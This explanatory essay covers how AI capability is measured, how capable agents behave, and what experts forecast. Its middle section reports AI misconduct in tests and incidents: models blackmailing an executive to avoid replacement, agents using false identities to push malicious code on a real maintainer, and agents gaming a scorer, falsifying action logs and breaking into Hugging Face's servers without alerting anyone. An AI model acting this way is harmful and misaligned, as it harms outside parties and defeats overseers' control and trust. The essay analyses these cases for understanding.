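A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and GPT-5's rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, although the model hadn't changed. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the same AI might have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in another field.

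There are doubts about the human times too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) showed that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between people's times, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, that could distort the doubling time too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether it did.

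In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This would make some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it doesn't account for the growth from one hour to 12.

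The professionals in METR's tests were also new to each task. If a new employee needs eight hours for a job that an experienced colleague does in two, METR counts it as an eight-hour task. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do what the experienced colleague does in a full working day.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. So in October, agents still failed or needed human help on about two thirds of the longer tasks.

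Agents' success rate depended heavily on the task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories of work, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some tasks that looked complete contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

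In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He thinks tests favour tidy tasks because a computer can score them, while real work is messy. He also argues the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

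OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of Naam's claims. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Naam is clearly right about the level, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February. His claim about growth is weaker, because an increase from 50 minutes to two hours in seven months is a doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months that METR's chart shows. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and growth at 80% reliability may differ from growth at 50%.

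Both sets of figures could be accurate. METR's own researchers found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer scored it. Working code may still be badly organised or fail to do what a colleague needed, and someone has to fix it.

### One model, very different scores

GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven a single system can be. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* with ARC Prize's own tests.

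| Test | Kind of work | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter set-up | Learning unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6%, with partial credit |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard set-up | Learning unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4% |

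FrontierMath's Tier 4 was hard for AI models until recently. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on an earlier version of the problems. Yet Astra still failed more than half of AutomationBench. The table doesn't show how models rank against people, because most of these tests have no human score beside them. A typical office worker might also score 41% on AutomationBench, or might score 90%.

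ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played the benchmark's games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had to work out the rules without instructions and got one attempt at each game. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people beat each one. In its records for the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of their 342 attempts (42%), so a single person who beat every game would be exceptional.

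The score also depends on how many actions the player uses. At launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, an AI's score on each level was

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. An AI that needed twice as many actions as the human reference would score only 25%. ARC Prize later raised the maximum slightly and changed the reference from the second-best player to the median one. A score of 62.7% could therefore come from failing more than a third of the levels, or from finishing all of them with about 26% more actions than the median player.

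The two set-ups differ in what Astra can remember. In the Standard set-up, Astra carries notes forward and has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute the higher score partly to this software. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software.

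With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here because it thought an AI would have to explore more before it understood a game. The comparison favored Astra in one respect, since ARC Prize gave its human players no notepad. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, not how long the player takes, so a move made after five minutes of thought still counts as one action.

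### How long AI stays near the human level

An AI that improves quickly at a task may equal people only briefly. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* discusses the idea that the difference between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI might pass both within the same year. Its author had found this convincing until Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at how quickly computers had improved.

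| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range between a rating of about 800, for a beginner, and 2882, the highest that any person had reached. A difference of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, so the best player is almost certain to beat the beginner. The range was wide enough that computer scientists spent half a century getting programs across it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) describes a similar path over a shorter time. Korzekwa (2020)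 dates the corresponding progress in StarCraft from 1998 to 2018. For image recognition, AI Impacts (2020) measured only the part of the range between untrained and trained people, which partly explains why the time it found was short.

Newer tests suggest that AI now crosses the human range faster. Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched in March 2026, and Astra passed the median player about six months later. But the test covers a narrow range of human ability, since ARC Prize chose puzzles that people with no training could solve. Developers also use far more money and computing power than chess programmers did. The older record is still a good reason to doubt that AI must quickly surpass people in every skill, and it may be a better guide than the newer tests to how AI will progress in judgement.

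Chess programs spent a long time within the human range of strength, but their speed did not necessarily stay equal to that of people. Tournament opponents get the same thinking time, so a program that drew level with a grandmaster was equally strong at the same speed. On a computer twice as fast, it could choose the same moves in half the time, so it equaled the grandmaster in both strength and speed only on one particular machine.

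### Equal quality at different speeds

Language models have no fixed speed either. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra ran about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter as with the Standard set-up. A developer can also let a model reason for longer, which made GPT-5 slower but better at GDPval's tasks. If an AI equals people in quality, its owner can often choose to use spare computing power for either better or faster work.

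The direct evidence is against the claim that an AI as good as a person would take about as long to do a task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. They often write a program in one go instead of revising it repeatedly, and they need to look up less. GDPval's ratio of 90 is much higher, perhaps because a model can produce a report almost as fast as it can write, while a programming agent has to wait for its code to run.

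METR's comparison overstates the agents' speed because it covers only successes and leaves out the time people spend waiting on failed attempts. People also save less time when they have to correct the result. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI have shortened the testing of experimental tools from several days to one. The work is not always cheap. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, compared with under a dollar per task on GDPval.

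An AI would most plausibly work at human speed when it has to click through software designed for people. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored lower. OpenAI gives no human times for these tasks, so Astra might be faster or slower than a practised office worker.

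## How capable agents behave in tests and incidents

An AI that works as well as a person and many times as fast could still be harmless if it never had a reason to use its abilities against anyone. Measurements of quality and speed can't show whether it would have such a reason, so researchers have looked at what AI systems do when they have an opportunity to cause harm, both in deliberate tests and in unintended incidents.

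### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun has long argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want status and power because they evolved as social animals, and both helped them survive and reproduce. AI has no such history, they argued, so it would not want to dominate anyone unless developers gave it that desire. LeCun also often mentions orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling one another.

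In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI doesn't need to want power for its own sake, because power helps with nearly any other goal. His example was a robot that only wants to play good chess. Unless its designers take precautions, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and a reason to take other people's computers, because it could play better with more of them. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he held that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that agents with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

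When the computer scientist Stuart Russell put this argument to LeCun in a 2019 online debate, LeCun answered that only a very foolish developer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. So the two sides agree that safeguards are necessary, and disagree mainly about how hard it is to build ones that work.

A small model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose an agent can try only one way of finishing its task. The permitted way succeeds with probability $p$ and a forbidden way with probability $q$, and $k$ measures how much the agent minds breaking the rules. It breaks them if

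$$q - k > p$$

Omohundro argues that $k$, the weight an agent gives to following the rules, is zero unless somebody makes it larger, while LeCun expects developers to make it large enough. If the permitted way works 60% of the time and the forbidden way 50%, the agent follows the rules even if it doesn't care about them. But if the permitted way can't work, its chance of success, $p$, is zero, and the agent follows the rules only if $k$ is at least 0.5. An agent might therefore behave well for a long time and then badly the first time it meets a task it can't do within the rules.

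Under the model, a single system that only equals people would have almost no chance of seizing control of a country, so it would have little reason to try even if it had no scruples. It might have a good chance of cheating on a test or breaking into a company. If human-level systems care too little about rules, the first signs would probably be smaller offences like these.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

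Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known controlled test of this kind. The researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In the main experiment, they told the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. Its incoming emails showed that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval.

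Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other versions of the story, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only the replacement or only the conflict over goals, but behaved normally when they faced neither. Telling the models not to do such things made the behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it.

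These results support Omohundro's reasoning, since nobody had asked the models to blackmail anyone and they often explained the blackmail as a way to protect their goal. But the scenario was very contrived. The researchers acknowledged that they had ruled out less harmful options and placed the compromising information where the model was unlikely to miss it. The models might have been following a plot common in the thrillers they were trained on.

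The researchers tried to test this objection by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. So it was not just playing along with a scenario it thought was fictional. But this comparison is weaker than an experiment because the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and a model inclined to blackmail may also be more inclined to say that the situation is real.

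The study included no human participants, so nobody can say whether 96% is higher or lower than the rate among people given the same emails. People playing a role might also blackmail a fictional executive. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human intentions into what they saw.

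Later models have done much better on this test. In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported almost no behaviour of this kind. It also reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and that it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Good scores may therefore partly reflect models recognising this now-famous scenario, so behaviour outside planned tests is more valuable as evidence.

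### One hundred and twenty-two runs in July

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by the summer of 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. This count can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

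In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of an exercise in which an agent had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated computer network. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

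| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The figure for Mythos 5 is less reliable than it seems, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The other models stayed within their task in all 44 of their runs, but they could still misbehave at a low rate. If they went beyond their task in 5% of runs, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

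In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit Demir from another false account. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

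AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, which is the case of $p = 0$ in the model above. But other agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools, because it thought models with safety training wouldn't need those instructions.

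It is also unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent found some coincidences between the simulated network and two unrelated developers, and concluded that both developers were part of the exercise. The final version of its code would not have worked outside the test network, although earlier versions could have compromised real users. An agent that attacks a stranger because it mistakes him for part of an exercise may not be malicious, but it can still harm him. Few human security testers would make this mistake, since they would usually ask first.

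### How the attack on Hugging Face began

In a much larger incident two weeks earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, known as a flag, as proof.

Some of these tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These were only 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of those that agents later discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

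$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave notes for others in a service that supplied the agents with software. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages there. OpenAI then invited outside investigators to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that roughly 1,200 agents had shared over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

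The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also read a record of their actions to check how they had obtained the flag. Almost everything they did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have had perfect scores within hours.

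The attack was fast. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

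People could have stopped the attack earlier, since the off switch worked throughout, but they didn't know they needed to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

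### How the agents divided the work

The agent that had started the message board was running out of computing budget when another agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The first agent sent its successor a file of everything it had learned. The successor decided to delegate the work instead of doing it all itself, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had received work that originated with it.

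The agents also invented rules. They could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When the message board became too crowded to read easily, one agent announced a personal mailbox, but no agent used it. Another agent apparently reinvented the idea five hours later, and this time it spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

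The agents often organised themselves badly. One gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another found that someone had overwritten its files although it had asked them to wait. One wrongly claimed, from almost no data, that it could predict when the agents' machines would restart. At least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A well-run company would have done better on most of these points, but this was a group of 1,200 agents that had existed for less than a week.

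The agents were also willing to sacrifice their own chances, which was more unusual. Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its task, so coordinators looked for volunteers whose budgets were nearly exhausted. One volunteer tried to crash its own machine to see whether it would restart. It never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. If an agent gives up a 5% chance of completing its own task to raise the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each, it loses 0.05 expected successes and the group gains 5. Many of these agents agreed to make sacrifices that an agent concerned only with its own score would refuse.

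This bears on whether copies would work together, which theoretical estimates of how many could run leave open. These agents had separate tasks and no instructions to help one another, yet Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. That is evidence for cooperation, but it probably doesn't mean that copies cooperate by nature, because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. OpenAI also found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during the training of the main model involved. Other training might produce copies that ignore or compete with each other.

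### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The reasons came from the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself before it acts. An agent could give more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
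| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Most agents gave both reasons, so the two accounts partly agree. When the AI systems had to pick one main motive per agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. In both accounts the agents wanted to pass a test, and none of the listed reasons is hostility towards Hugging Face or people in general.

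Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The first claim has held up less well than the second, because the chains of thought show that agents often knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent summed up its decision as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

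A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulation. Despite their concern about manipulation, the second and third agents kept using systems they had no right to use. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

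In the model above, the agents' $k$ was above zero but usually far too small. Their behaviour fits Omohundro's argument about resources, because they collected credentials and computer access without a clear idea of how these would help. It fits his argument about survival less well. Some agents backed up their notes in case their machines restarted, but others gave up their own runs for the group, and when Hugging Face shut agents out, several just reported the loss of access or waited. The sacrifices show that self-preservation isn't an automatic result of being capable, but they don't refute Omohundro, because an agent that expects to fail its task has little reason to preserve itself for the task's sake.

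In at least 96 transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its own actions, though every case the investigators found was a small test. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, and most of the clearest ones involved misleading labels on malicious files sent to Hugging Face.

All of these findings depend on transcripts that were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators had no time to check the table's classifications in detail. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A chain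 of thought may also omit some of what caused an agent to act. The broad findings are probably right, because OpenAI reached similar ones, but a difference such as 25 against 21 means very little.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected that the recent incidents were publicity stunts to show off the developers' new tools. That is hard to believe of this break-in, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

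### Numbers and skill

Together, the agents did some things that none of them could have done alone. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent, however capable, could watch the scorer at work. Several agents set up programs to send a message to the board after their runs ended. One of these messages included the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and the agents still running used it to plan further experiments.

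A large group of agents can also spread discoveries quickly. The agent that found the credentials found a way into Hugging Face's data the next morning, and another agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Once others had confirmed the first of these break-ins, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Several hundred people would need meetings and training before most of them could use a method that one of them had invented overnight.

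But it is much less clear that the attack needed 700 agents. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to its internal research model, and a handful of agents made the breakthroughs. Many of the rest repeated what others had done, and the coordinator flagged the duplicated effort. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Despite their numbers, the agents never achieved their goal in the period under study, and they spent days searching Hugging Face for a scorer that wasn't there. Separating the effect of numbers from that of skill would require giving the same tasks and the same total computing budget to agents that really were isolated, and nobody has reported such an experiment.

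These agents also had specialist skills that average people lack, even in large numbers. They found software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. A thousand copies of a competent office worker would not have broken into anything. Yet the agents' judgement was so poor that they never discovered they had already won. An attacker with better judgement would have had no reason to attack, which shows how troublesome uneven abilities can be.

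The situation was also unusual. OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards, and the main model was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board. Unlike an equally skilled person, the model had spent months in training that sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended, and it did so more often as training went on.

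OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to break into other systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This suggests developers can raise $k$ considerably by fairly simple means, as LeCun would expect. But if there were a very large number of agents, some would still misbehave.

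### When people supply the aim

An AI can behave dangerously while following its instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported disrupting an espionage campaign by a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

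The people chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to verify its account. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product is powerful.

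Anthropic noted that the attackers relied largely on ordinary security tools, which human hackers also use, and that Claude added speed and scale. Claude's skill was not the main novelty, so the campaign is closer than the Hugging Face attack to the case of an AI that merely equals people. A state that already employs hackers gains little from adding one such AI, but a great deal from running as many as it can afford.

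The remedies also differ. OpenAI's agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had always kept to their assigned tasks. The same reliability would have helped the spies, because the task they had assigned was to break into other people's computers.

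## What researchers and forecasters expect

Tests and incidents can only involve existing AI systems, so for later systems people often turn to the expectations of those who build and study AI. Pollsters have questioned these experts for more than fifty years. Around 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 computer scientists on topics including the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that about half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

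Later pollsters have asked for probabilities. The answers most relevant to a human-level AI are about how long AI would stay near that level and how likely a disaster would be.

### From the human level to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied (31%). They asked how likely it was that, once a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", another machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30 years.

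AI Impacts has asked a similar question of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working email addresses. Each person saw only some of the questions, and 282 answered this one. Their median answers were 10% and 60%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second figure was 50% in 2016.

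The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of when the probability of superintelligence would reach 50% if the chance were the same in every year between the two dates.

| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even chance after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 15% | 90% | 9 years |
| Philosophy of AI conference, 2012 | 10% | 60% | 22 years |
| Greek AI researchers, 2013 | 5% | 55% | 26 years |
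| 100 most cited AI authors, 2013 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All four groups, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% | 15 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% | 22 years |

Taken at face value, these answers support neither the view that AI will pass the human level within months nor the view that it will settle there. The early survey's overall result also depends on who replied. People from the AGI conferences, who expected the fastest progress, gave 42% of the replies, while the most cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at no more than 50%.

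The two surveys measure time from different points. The period in the AI Impacts survey begins only when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and by then AI might have been far ahead of people at most tasks for years.

AI Impacts also counted a machine as "vastly better" than people if it was vastly cheaper. Suppose a machine costs as much as a worker at first, and its cost then falls fourfold each year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate. After five years it would cost about a thousandth as much, so it would arguably meet that definition without having become any more capable. A median of only 60% after 30 years is therefore surprisingly low. Respondents may have expected costs to level off, been thinking of jobs that need expensive robots, or taken the question to be about ability.

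AI Impacts asked another group how likely AI was to make technological progress dramatically faster, such as ten times as fast. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These are higher than the figures for superintelligence, which suggests that many researchers think AI could transform technology without being vastly better than people. A third group assessed the argument that AI research done by AI would cause such a speed-up within five years. Of this group, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely.

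People inside the leading companies may expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Company researchers see systems that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress. All of these answers predate METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before.

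### Dates that move by decades

AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Those respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Respondents had given a date of 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016.

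When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the forecast was 2098. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, with forecasts of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the contrast "makes no sense".

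Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that respondents reached the two questions differently. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon, and think of one that machines would take over among the last. Picturing a difficult job may make full automation seem further away. The form of the question mattered too. In 2023, people asked to name a year for each probability put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

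The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in this survey, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

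The panel has underestimated AI progress before. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to suspect the experts' date for AGI is also too late. But programming is among the easiest skills to train and test, so their forecast for it may be further off than their forecast for all occupations.

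Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* summarized the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. A reader objected that this misreported the question, which asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert certain that progress would be slow might still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid.

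Some researchers think AGI already exists. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints, between 1 and 9 October 2026. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that 22.3% said AGI exists already and 5.9% said the same of superintelligence. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its training. This definition is much less demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

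Those percentages represent 23 and about six people. Even in a random sample of 103, 22.3% would be compatible with a true share from about 14% to 30%, and people who choose to answer an online survey aren't a random sample. The same caution applies to the finding, in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The survey shows that some published researchers believe AGI exists, but not how common that belief is. It also suggests that at least 17 of the 23 think AI has reached the human level without going far beyond it.

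### How likely a disaster is

In the table, "extinction or similar" stands for human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | Long-run impact "extremely bad" | Not given | 18% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | Long-run impact "extremely bad" | Not given | 8% |
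| AI Impacts, 2023 | Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar from AI advances | 10% | 18.3% |

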